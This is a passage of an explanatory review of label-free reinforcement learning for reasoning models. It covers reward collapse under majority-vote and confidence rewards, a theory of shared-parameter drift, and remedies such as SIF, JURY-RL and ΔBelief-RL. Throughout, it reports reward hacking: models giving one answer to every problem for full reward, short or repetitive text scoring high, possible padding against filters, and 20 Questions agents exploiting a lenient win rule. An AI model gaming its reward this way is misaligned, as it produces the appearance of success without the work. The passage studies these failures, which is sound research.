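Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had already reported that reward rose while accuracy fell in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which also used majority votes as the reward. In the extreme case, according to Ding, their model gave the same answer to every problem and still earned the full reward.

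He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by changing the training settings. The table shows what happened with the voting reward.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| One update per problem instead of one per 64 problems | Collapse within 20 batches of 64 problems |
| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 | Collapse within 180 updates |
| 16 rollouts per problem | Collapse within 220 updates |
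| KL penalty with β = 0.005 | Collapse about 40 updates later, with less steady training |
| More random sampling (temperature 1.2 instead of 1.0) | Stable for longer, but a lower peak |
| The most stable settings combined | Collapse at about 1,000 updates |

In the first row, the policy generated rollouts for 64 problems at once and then made 64 small updates, so the later updates used outdated rewards, based on votes from before the policy changed. The rows on rollouts are less intuitive, because a vote among 32 answers is more reliable than one among 8. He and colleagues' explanation is that a larger vote also pushes the model more strongly and consistently towards the majority answer, right or wrong. The KL penalty pulled the model back towards its old behaviour while the reward pulled it away, and training wavered between the two.

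In a more extreme test, the researchers collected one set of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates without renewing the votes. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. Some of the votes were presumably correct, so wrong pseudo-labels alone are unlikely to explain the drop. So many updates on old rollouts could also damage a model in other ways.

### Five rewards and how they fail

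He and colleagues also compared five rewards on the same model and problems, and tuned the settings for each reward separately. The rewards failed in different ways.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. He et al. suggest that majority voting declined slowly because it scores only the final answer, so the policy can't raise its reward by writing text that is easy to predict. They consider self-certainty a less aggressive reward than direct probability.

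The other three rewards failed in ways that Zhao and colleagues had also seen. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers. The two entropy rewards, one based on token entropy and the other on average log probability of the tokens written, led to repetition.

The paper suggests that averaging would probably stop the probability reward from favoring short answers. The second entropy reward is already averaged this way, but training on it makes answers repetitive instead of too short. Both rewards are highest for undesirable text, and longer training gives the policy more time to learn to produce it.

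A planner could fail in the same ways. A reward for total probability would favour a plan that drives to the warehouse and stops, and a reward for average probability would favour one that keeps driving between the depot and the warehouse.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see what sharpening does to individual answers, He and colleagues picked 25 random problems from MATH500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one for 100 rounds. The reward was the average log probability of the tokens. They checked the model's greedy answer, which is produced by choosing the most likely token at each step.

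In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct. It only raised the probability of answers the model was already likely to give. Two problems went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-reward rollout was usually correct. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward rollout kept switching between correct and incorrect.

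These runs support the description of training as amplification, at least for this reward and model. But another experiment showed that amplifying a mistake on one problem can improve the answer to another. The researchers chose six problems on which the top-scoring rollout was mostly wrong and trained a copy of the model on each. They then tested these copies on two other problems, where the greedy answers were wrong before training and correct afterward.

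The two test problems were the ones that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs. On these problems, the model's most confident rollouts were already mostly correct, so almost any training that made the model more decisive might have fixed them. The result shows that sharpening can carry over from one problem to another, but not how often this helps, and the same transfer could spread a mistake.

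### Why small training sets lasted longer

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run used 32 problems per update and lasted 600 updates. The runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. This result held each time the researchers repeated the runs for the three smallest sizes with different random subsets. They tested no size between 128 and 512.

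Training on the small sets remained stable even though the model saw each problem far more often. In 600 updates, each of 32 problems came up 600 times, while each of 16,384 problems came up about once. Repetition often causes overfitting, in which a model learns particular examples at the expense of general skill, but He and colleagues think overfitting protected the model in this case. With only 32 problems, the model could become confident about its answers through small, local changes, whereas hundreds of problems required changes that altered its behaviour everywhere.

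To support this, they measured how far each policy had moved from the original model. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the KL divergence was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as high. This fits the explanation, but a factor of two is a modest difference between a stable model and a collapsed one, and the measurement doesn't show which changes caused the collapse.

GRPO itself probably contributes as well. A group of rollouts with identical scores produces no update, so a problem stops changing the weights once all 8 rollouts agree. The model trained on 32 problems soon reached near-complete agreement on all of them. A set that small can reach this point before much else in the model has changed. With 16,384 problems, the rollouts still disagree on most of them after one pass, so the vote keeps changing the weights.

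Test-time training usually uses small datasets, which may be why it has looked safe. In one comparison, the researchers trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and scores rose on both AMC and AIME 2024 without a collapse. With the same training on DAPO-17k, scores rose and then fell. Training on a small dataset can still fail, as Wang and colleagues' TTRL run on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 did.

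In the most surprising test, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems that it usually got wrong. To find these, they sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and selected problems where the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training used only 8 rollouts, so in the first updates the most common answer was still correct by chance on one or two of the 32 problems. After 100 updates, it was wrong on all 32. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

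He and colleagues take this as evidence that small sets avoid collapse through local overfitting. The result is weaker evidence that voting teaches mathematics, because the model can't have learned correct answers from votes that were almost all wrong. As with the gains from incorrect answers in *Spurious Rewards*, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers in the required format. Voting rewards this even when the chosen answer is wrong. The experiment had no format-only reward to measure how much this contributed.

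### Using collapse as a measurement

Some models collapse much earlier than others, so He and colleagues propose using the timing to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. They define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training on majority votes. Reward accuracy falls this low only when almost every rollout agrees with its majority answer and almost every majority answer is wrong.

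The table compares this number with each model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass of training with the answer key. The last column shows a common alternative that needs no training, which is the share of problems solved by at least one of 256 attempts minus the share solved by a single attempt. Both gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from answer-key training | Gain from 256 attempts |
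|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Apart from one tie, the models that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from the answer key, including within the Qwen family. The alternative ranks the models in roughly the right order but puts Qwen2.5-7B first. However, there are only seven models, and some differences, such as 6.7 versus 7.1 points, are too small to mean much on a 30-problem benchmark.

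The test also takes less compute than full training. With settings that speed up the collapse, testing all seven models took a total of 662 batches of problems and at most about 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for answer-key training. Models can swap places in the ranking under these settings, though the paper describes the order as relatively stable.

He and colleagues define the measure using reward accuracy, which compares the vote's rewards with those from an answer key. They say the measure needs no correct answers, but that is true only of the training. Someone without a key would need a substitute, such as the point at which the model starts giving the same answer to unrelated problems. The measure is also undefined for a model that doesn't collapse during the test.

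### A push that every problem shares

Training becomes less stable with more problems, which sharpening on single problems doesn't explain. Ding, at Columbia University, proposes an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Some parameters mainly affect the answer to one problem and change only when that problem comes up. Others affect all answers in the same way, for example through a preference for short answers or for a particular number, and every problem updates them.

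Ding's simplest model has N problems, each with two possible answers, "plus" and "minus". The model's preference on problem i is a logit zᵢ, which is the logarithm of the odds of "plus":

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, v is shared by all problems, and λ is the strength of the coupling, meaning how strongly v affects each answer. If the model votes with three rollouts per problem and p is the probability of "plus", the average push from the vote is

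F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero when p is 50%, because neither answer leads. It grows with the lead, peaks when p reaches about 79%, and then shrinks because nearly all rollouts already agree.

Suppose "plus" has a probability of 62% on half the problems and "minus" has a probability of 62% on the other half, which correspond to logits of +0.5 and −0.5. The two groups push v in opposite directions with a strength of 0.058 each, so v doesn't move. Now suppose random noise shifts every logit by +0.1. The "plus" group's push grows to 0.067 and the "minus" group's shrinks to 0.047. The average push is now +0.010, which moves v further in the direction of the shift.

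If the model is confident, the reverse happens. At logits of +2 and −2, the favoured answers have a probability of 88%, and a shift of +0.1 makes the "minus" group push harder than the "plus" group, so the combined push cancels the shift. The boundary between the two cases is a logit of 1.317, or a probability of 79%.

Training moves each problem towards its own majority answer, and once most problems have passed 79%, a shared shift can no longer grow. Each of N problems gets only 1/N of the training, so a larger set takes longer to reach that point, while the shared shift grows at a rate proportional to λ² regardless of N. With enough problems, the shift becomes large enough to flip the undecided ones before most have passed 79%, and all problems end with the same answer.

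This gives a critical number of problems, above which training tends to collapse:

critical N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² G)

G depends only on the initial confidence and is larger when the model is less certain. For logits of ±0.5, G is 0.514. Ding obtained the constant 2.6 by fitting simulations of the same simple model. The critical number is about 506 with a coupling of 0.1 and about 126 with a coupling of 0.2.

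These couplings are illustrative. No one has measured λ for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the resemblance to He and colleagues' threshold between 128 and 512 problems is not evidence for the theory. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also change the threshold a lot. In the simulations with Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, the critical number at a coupling of 0.2 was 899.

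Simulations supported the dependence on confidence and coupling. At a coupling of 0.1, the critical number rose from 189 when the favoured answers started at 54% to 8,740 when they started at 75%. When they started above 79%, no answers changed in any run, even with many more problems and much longer training. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the same as guessing.

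For a planner, the shared preference could be a habit such as ending a plan one action early. Every problem where the vote favours the shorter plan would strengthen the habit, and it could spread to problems where the missing action unloads the parcel. This extrapolates from two-answer problems, and Ding's study doesn't test it.

### Testing the theory on a small network

Ding also trained small Transformers, the same general type of network as a language model, on a task with six digits. The answer is "plus" if the first three digits have the larger sum and "minus" if the last three do. Ding trained each network briefly on correct answers, then on the majority vote among its own answers.

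One version of the network had a strong shared coupling. In another version, Ding removed it by running the network twice, with the two halves of the input swapped the second time. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels anything that raises both equally. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added back a coupling at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, at least in such a small network.

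The ordinary version also became less stable when trained on more problems. In one series, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems and all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which made the networks less certain, led to more collapses.

The theory did worse at predicting which ordinary networks would fail. Ding measured each network before it began training on votes, put the measurements into the simple model, and predicted the result for 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems. The predictions matched the outcome of most runs in 71% of the cases, whereas predicting a collapse every time would have been right in 73%.

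The predictions ranked the risk of individual runs fairly well, but they were badly calibrated. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, but 71% of the 924 runs collapsed. Much of the ranking accuracy came from correctly predicting that networks without a shared coupling were safe. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed.

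One reason is that the theory treats the coupling between problems as fixed, but training changes it. In some networks, learning from one problem at first helped the model become confident in its own answers to the others, which protects against collapse. This protection weakened within a single pass through the data. In the ordinary networks, however, the coupling changed little, so their unexpected collapses need another explanation.

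To block the shared shift, Ding added a bonus for keeping "plus" and "minus" equally common across the batch. A large enough bonus stopped the networks from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The networks ended up confident and balanced, but they were following some rule unrelated to the sums. Giving the same answer to every problem is therefore only the most obvious kind of collapse, and a developer who checks only whether a planner's outputs remain varied could miss a failure.

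Ding did not test a pretrained language model and calls such a test the most important next step. Until someone does it, the theory remains a plausible explanation of He and colleagues' threshold. In a small network, there is good evidence for the theory's mechanism, but its numerical predictions were poor.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. conclude that intrinsic rewards lead to "inevitable collapse" when training goes beyond what the model already knows. They also call the rise and fall in performance universal across methods. In their tuning experiments, nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the best combination only postponed the fall. This is strong evidence that tuning alone won't prevent collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on thousands of problems.

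The evidence as a whole does not show that collapse is inevitable. The clearest exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. Its reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout training on majority votes, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to nearly zero by update 200. Self-certainty is a partial exception, because training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on it caused neither collapse nor much improvement, regardless of the number of rollouts. Zhang and colleagues saw clear declines with the same reward on other models, so this stability may not be general.

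The distilled model started with lower entropy than the base model, and Ding's theory predicts that confident models are more stable. But prior training doesn't always protect a model permanently. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example responses improved at first and then collapsed, though later than the base model, which had failed by update 40. One accurate run also doesn't prove that the distilled model would have stayed accurate indefinitely, since even Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted about 1,000 updates under the best settings.

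The condition in the claim also makes it hard to test, because a collapse can always be explained by saying that training went beyond the model's knowledge, and the absence of one by saying that it didn't. A proper test would measure in advance how often the model's confident answers are correct, then use that to predict when accuracy will fall. The Model Collapse Step doesn't do this, because it records the collapse only after it has happened.

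The models in these comparisons are also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Within each Qwen generation, the larger general-purpose model lasted longer before collapsing: 383 updates versus 280 for Qwen3, and 245 versus 221 for Qwen2.5. But Llama 3.1 8B lasted only 40 updates, so what a model learned before this training seems to matter more than its size. It is not known whether a much larger reasoning model would collapse later, or not at all within a useful length of training.

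## Attempts to stop self-reinforcement: filters, second models and checks

In the collapse experiments, better training settings mostly postponed the decline, so several groups have changed the reward instead. One filters the model's own confidence more carefully, while others add information from a second model, a few human examples or a proof checker. Filtering can discard unreliable confidence scores, but it cannot detect a confident wrong answer because it adds no information from outside the model.

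### Filtering the model's own confidence

The October 2026 method SIF adds no outside information. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, start from a weakness in Intuitor, which averages self-certainty over a whole answer. A high average can hide very uncertain passages. SIF compares the answers at several levels of certainty instead:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a problem, and SIF sets aside any shorter than 550 tokens.
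2. For each remaining answer, it sorts the tokens from most to least certain, spaces ten windows of 100 tokens evenly across the ranking, and averages each window.
3. It compares the answers in pairs. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. An answer that beats at least three quarters of the others gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
5. GRPO updates the policy, skipping problems on which all the remaining answers have the same reward.

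If all eight answers are long enough, a winner must beat six of the other seven, and at most two answers can do that. Many problems have no winner, so the model learns nothing from them.

Training lasted 115 updates, one pass through the MATH problems. On Qwen3-1.7B, Intuitor's validation accuracy peaked at 73.4% after 30 updates and was zero by update 80. Between the midpoint and the end of training, accuracy on the training batches fell from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF and from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor. The next table gives average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. "Best" is the saved version with the highest validation accuracy, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

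| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, best | SIF, last | Answer key, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

Two simpler changes to Intuitor didn't prevent the collapse. Rewarding the two answers with the highest average self-certainty raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but final accuracy was 6.1%. Discarding 40% of the answers at random gave a final accuracy of 15.1%. So the stability doesn't come merely from using 0-or-1 rewards or training on fewer answers, although Lu and colleagues ran each test only once.

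The runs were long enough to show that SIF outlasts Intuitor, but too short to show that it avoids collapse. Under He and colleagues' most stable settings, majority voting lasted about 1,000 updates before failing. The learning rate in the SIF runs also fell towards zero, which may have contributed to their late stability. Lu and colleagues trained two models on unlabelled test questions, and all seven benchmark scores were higher after 80 updates, but test-time training is often stable with plain voting too. They do not guarantee that SIF will remain stable.

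It is also unclear how well SIF identifies correct answers. At the end of training, 73.3% of the answers used in the update were correct, only slightly more than the 71.1% of all answers. Both figures cover winners and losers, not just the rewarded answers. SIF beat training with the answer key on both Qwen models, although it can't have identified correct answers more accurately than the key. Part of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps the rule that excludes short answers.

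The filter may not stop padding either. A long stretch of very predictable text would push an answer's uncertain tokens down the ranking and raise the average of most of the ten windows.

### Asking a second model

A second model adds what it learned from different training. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, May 2026) rewards a small model for writing text to which another model, the verifier, assigns high probability. The verifier reads the output and computes the probability of each token, given the prompt and the text so far, rather than writing a verdict. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.

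Models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so the method matches their tokens by character. If the verifier treats "warehouse" as one token and the policy splits it into "ware" and "house", "ware" gets four ninths of the log probability and "house" gets five ninths. GRPO then compares the rewards at each position across the group, so different parts of an answer can have different advantages.

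Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended requests, which usually have no single answer to vote on. They tested them on 805 prompts, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71.4% of comparisons with its untrained version but only 34.0% with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. When trained with RENT, the entropy reward, the same model won 58.0% and 16.0% of these comparisons, respectively. The researchers list the lack of such a comparison as a limitation, although their results include one. They also say an OLMo model matched a version trained on preference data, but it won only 44.0% of comparisons with that version.

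They claim that because the verifier is independent, "the signal cannot be gamed through self-consistency". In a narrow sense this is true, because repeating the same answer in every rollout earns nothing extra unless the verifier also finds that answer likely. But there are other ways to exploit the reward. If π is the policy, φ is the verifier and H is entropy, the average reward for a complete output is

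E[log φ] = −KL(π ‖ φ) − H(π)

The first term rewards the policy for resembling the verifier, and the second rewards it for producing less varied output. Without a penalty for moving away from the old model, the best policy would always write the verifier's most probable output, even if that output was wrong. Easy, repetitive text could also score well, as it did with Intuitor's frozen scorer.

A second model helps only with errors it doesn't share with the first. If both models learned from similar web pages that the van's average speed is 50 km/h, the verifier might give "50" a probability of 0.6 and "48" a probability of 0.2. The rewards at that position would then be −0.51 for the wrong answer and −1.61 for the right one. Suppose each model prefers a wrong answer on 30% of problems. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of problems, but if they fail on the same problems,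 both are wrong on 30%. Gorbett and Shirazi don't report how much the two models' errors overlap.

They did vary the verifier while training Qwen2.5-0.5B. A win rate of 50% in the middle column would mean no change.

| Verifier | Win rate against untrained version | Win rate against instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% | 25.2% |
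| Gemma 4 E4B, from Google | 70.0% | 34.0% |

Much of the gain over the untrained version didn't require a second model. The weakest trained verifier was a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, even though it came from a different family than the policy, so a verifier has to be capable as well as independent. The judges are also language models, and any bias they share with the verifier would look like an improvement in quality. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the policy could drift towards the verifier's style or repeat outputs the verifier scores highly. They saw neither problem, but they didn't test long training.

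### A few human examples

Human examples can keep a model's self-made problems from drifting. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems and another learns from the majority answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, December 2025) reports that the improvement from this training soon levels off or reverses, because the model's biases grow stronger with each round and its problems become more alike. The paper's method, R-Few, adds examples from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers taken from the web.

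Each time the first copy writes a problem, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The second copy trains on a mixture of human and self-made problems, concentrating on those of medium difficulty. The human examples have twice the weight, so the model doesn't forget them. The paper also describes a measure of how closely a new problem resembles the human ones, but the printed reward formula doesn't include it.

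The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full WebInstruct collection.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

One percent of WebInstruct is about 2,300 examples, and 5% is about 11,600. The 5% sample is "minimal" only relative to the full collection, since it is larger than the whole MATH training set, which has 7,500 problems. On the smaller model, R-Few also scored below SPICE, which averaged 51.4. SPICE generates questions from documents and takes the answers from the same text.

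Yu and colleagues claim only that R-Few delays the plateau. The human examples influence the topics and wording of the new problems, but the labels still come from the majority vote. If most rollouts agree on a wrong answer to a self-made problem, only what the model learned from human answers to other problems can counteract the error. For a planner, examples that include loading might produce more problems about loading, but the model could still get those problems wrong.

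### Votes propose, proofs decide

JURY-RL, from April 2026, checks the majority answer itself. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The method starts with eight rollouts and checks only the most common answer:

1. One model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, trying up to eight versions.
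2. A second model checks that a translation means the same as the original and selects one.
3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks each proof.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

Each of the three models has 32 billion parameters, while the policies trained in the main experiments have 1.7 to 7 billion. For the average-speed problem, the Lean statement could be that 2d / (d/40 + d/60) equals 48 for any positive distance d, which is provable. With 50 in place of 48, no valid proof exists. But if the problem is wrongly translated as (40 + 60) / 2 equals 50, Lean will accept a correct proof of a statement that describes the wrong problem.

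Such translation errors explain most of why the reward is less reliable than Lean. On the training set, the system accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. A language model used as a judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

### When there is no proof

A correct answer can lack a proof because the translation failed or because the model didn't find a proof in 16 attempts. In one run, the most common answer had no accepted proof on 47.0% of problems at the start and 29.3% after 400 updates, so how the method handles these problems matters a great deal.

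Rewarding the majority anyway would return to plain voting, while giving every rollout zero would teach the model nothing. JURY-RL instead lowers the reward of the most common answer and compares the other answers with one another. If α is the majority's share of the rollouts, a rollout with the majority answer gets

r = −cα + cα²

and any other rollout gets

r = α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here z is the share of the other minority rollouts that give the same answer, z̄ is the average of z over the minority, and c is a constant set to 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards always add up to zero. Suppose the eight answers to the average-speed problem are split as follows, and there is no proof for 50.

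| Answer | Rollouts | z | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | – | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 48 | 3 | 2/3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

The fallback helps here because 48 is correct. But if four rollouts had answered 48 and Lean had found no proof, the fallback would have favoured a wrong runner-up. Chen and colleagues say that the method doesn't reinforce an unverified consensus. This is true of the leading answer, but the runner-up gains a positive advantage without proof.

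The correction can be large even though c is small. Suppose six of eight rollouts give one answer without a proof and the other two share a different answer. The raw rewards are tiny, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation. The six each get an advantage of −0.58 and the two each get +1.73, as if the minority answer had been proved correct.

The runner-up is often wrong too. Chen and colleagues report that when the most common answer was wrong, 78% to 85% of the groups contained no correct answer. In those groups, any positive reward from the fallback goes to a wrong answer. The fallback may still help by keeping the answers varied, so that the model doesn't settle on one wrong answer. The number of different answers per problem stayed high during JURY-RL training, whereas with voting it soon dropped.

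The researchers tested several fallbacks. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Vote, without proofs | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proofs; vote if no proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proofs; zero if no proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
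| Proofs; JURY-RL fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL nearly matches or slightly beats the answer key on average. Its validation accuracy also rose steadily, while the confidence rewards collapsed in the same comparison. But the second and third rows should be the same method, because both rules, as the paper defines them, give a reward of 1 to the most common answer whether or not there is a proof. Yet their scores differ by 4.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 7.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Either the results vary a lot between runs or the two set-ups differed in some other way. The JURY-RL fallback beats a zero reward by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The evidence for checking proofs at all is somewhat stronger, but the same uncertainty affects it.

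Checking initially adds about 200 seconds to an update that would otherwise take 100, but the system stores its results and can reuse them when an answer comes up again. The problem must also be written in Lean. The translator produced usable statements for 95.4% of MATH500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems, and a holiday plan would be even harder to formalize.

### Checking one's own arithmetic

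He and colleagues look for a reliable signal in the gap in difficulty between generating an answer and verifying it, which is large for some problems. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the player must reach a target using the given numbers. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, one solution is 25 × 4 − 6. Checking it takes two calculations and a check that each number appears once, but finding a solution can take much longer. With six numbers, there are about 31 million ways to write an expression that uses them all, though many are equivalent.

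He et al. had the model check its own Countdown solutions during training on 4,000 problems. Reward accuracy dropped at first and then recovered, unlike in the voting runs that collapsed. The results for base models also depended on the wording of the checking prompt, as did the results for Gemini's plan critiques. He et al. report sustained improvement without the collapse seen with intrinsic rewards, but call the evidence preliminary.

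They classify this reward as external because it relies on checking being easier than solving, not on the model's confidence. But by the definition used for the other methods, a reward based on the model's own verdict is intrinsic, even if the check is easy. The paper also doesn't make clear how the experiment used its ground-truth scorer, a program that checks whether a solution is valid. If the program only measured the accuracy of the model's verdicts, the recovery suggests that a model can correct its own judging during training. If it contributed to the reward, the recovery is much less surprising.

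Even on the more favourable reading, Countdown is an unusually easy case, because checking a solution takes only a few calculations and the numbers in the prompt. In theory, Blocksworld plans are also easier to check than to generate, but a model can use this only if it checks them reliably, which GPT-4 didn't.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier for written proofs before using it as a reward. The developers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the solutions. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors 0.5, and one with a fundamental flaw 0. Experts also rated the verifier's criticisms, so that it couldn't earn a high reward by giving the right score while citing an invented fault. In the last rounds of training, repeated automatic checks replaced the human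 scores. The model that writes the proofs also learns to assess them, but the verifier first learned what counts as an error from human judgements.

### Which remedies are still intrinsic

SIF is the only one of these methods whose reward is clearly intrinsic throughout. Cross-Model Entropy's reward is external because it comes from a second model, even though no person labels anything. R-Few combines an intrinsic reward for the self-made problems with human answers for the rest. JURY-RL's reward is external when Lean accepts a proof, but intrinsic when the method falls back on the policy's own answers alone. DeepSeekMath-V2 relies on human scores, at first directly and later through the verifier trained on them. The Countdown reward is intrinsic if it consists only of the model's verdicts, and at least partly external if the ground-truth scorer contributes to it.

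## Planners that act over many steps: rewards from changing beliefs and from experience

Most of the rewards described so far apply to a finished answer. A planner that acts may take dozens of steps before it succeeds or fails, and the result doesn't show which steps mattered. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Suppose a planner has to find a parcel that could be in any of 100 warehouses. It asks a dispatcher ten yes-or-no questions, three of them useless, and then sends the van to the right place. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so it reinforces all ten questions equally, or discourages them all if the search fails.

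*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that a single success or failure becomes less informative as the number of steps rises, and that researchers have responded by building signals for individual steps. A model's own probabilities are one possible source of these signals.

### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward each question according to how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the true answer. They call the method ΔBelief-RL. After turn t, a program adds a short prompt to the conversation ("Is the secret ...") and computes bₜ, the probability that the model would continue with the true answer. The change in belief is

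ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

Suppose the planner assigns equal probability to all 100 warehouses and asks whether the parcel is in the northern half. Whatever the answer, the probability of the right warehouse doubles from 1% to 2%, so its log-probability rises by log 2, or 0.69. If the planner asks about one warehouse instead, it has a 1% chance of a rise of 4.61 and a 99% chance of a rise of 0.01, which averages 0.06. Over many searches, the reward therefore favours questions that split the possibilities evenly, provided the model's probabilities respond sensibly to the answers.

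The full reward for a turn is

rₜ = outcome + λ max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) + penalties

Every turn receives an outcome reward of 2 if the planner eventually succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. λ weights the belief reward, and max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) replaces any fall in belief with zero. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for repeating a question and 5 for an invalid one. GRPO compares the reward for each turn with the rewards for the same turn in other rollouts, so two questions in one rollout can have different advantages.

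The training task was the game 20 Questions, in which the planner has 20 turns to identify a secret word. The planners were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered their questions. The planners first trained on 8,918 example questions from games won by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 words, with 16 games per group. The table gives the percentage of games they won on 433 new words.

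| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions only | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Examples, then standard multi-turn GRPO | 16.5 | 24.4 |
| Examples, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8 | 33.7 |

An appendix gives 35.7% instead of 33.7% for the last result. With either figure, the belief reward clearly improved on GRPO with the same penalties and outcome reward. The trained 4B model also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that was not trained on this game and won 14.4% of its games.

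Some of this success comes from learning the rules of the environment. The simulated user ends the game with a win whenever a question mentions the secret word, even as one example in a list. The trained models learned to ask about a category and name several of its members, which Auzina and colleagues describe as the best policy under these rules. The same rules applied to GRPO, so they don't explain its lower score, but the percentages would probably be lower if each question allowed only one guess.

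Models trained with ΔBelief-RL also did better on tasks they hadn't trained on. At 4 billion parameters, the model beat GRPO on a first attempt by 12.6 percentage points at guessing a person's home city, 11.1 at diagnosing a customer's problem and 28.5 at solving murder mysteries. In 20 Questions, it kept its lead over the version trained only on examples even when each had up to 128 attempts per word, whereas in the EMPO experiments the untrained model caught up when it had enough attempts. The lasting lead in 20 Questions suggests that ΔBelief-RL did more than increase how often the model played as well as it already could.

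The explanation for the gain is less certain for the 1.7B model than for the 4B model. In the 4B model, belief in the true word rose faster during a game after ΔBelief-RL than after GRPO. In the 1.7B model, there was no visible difference in how fast belief rose among the three versions, although the success rate rose by eight points.

### Why the weight matters

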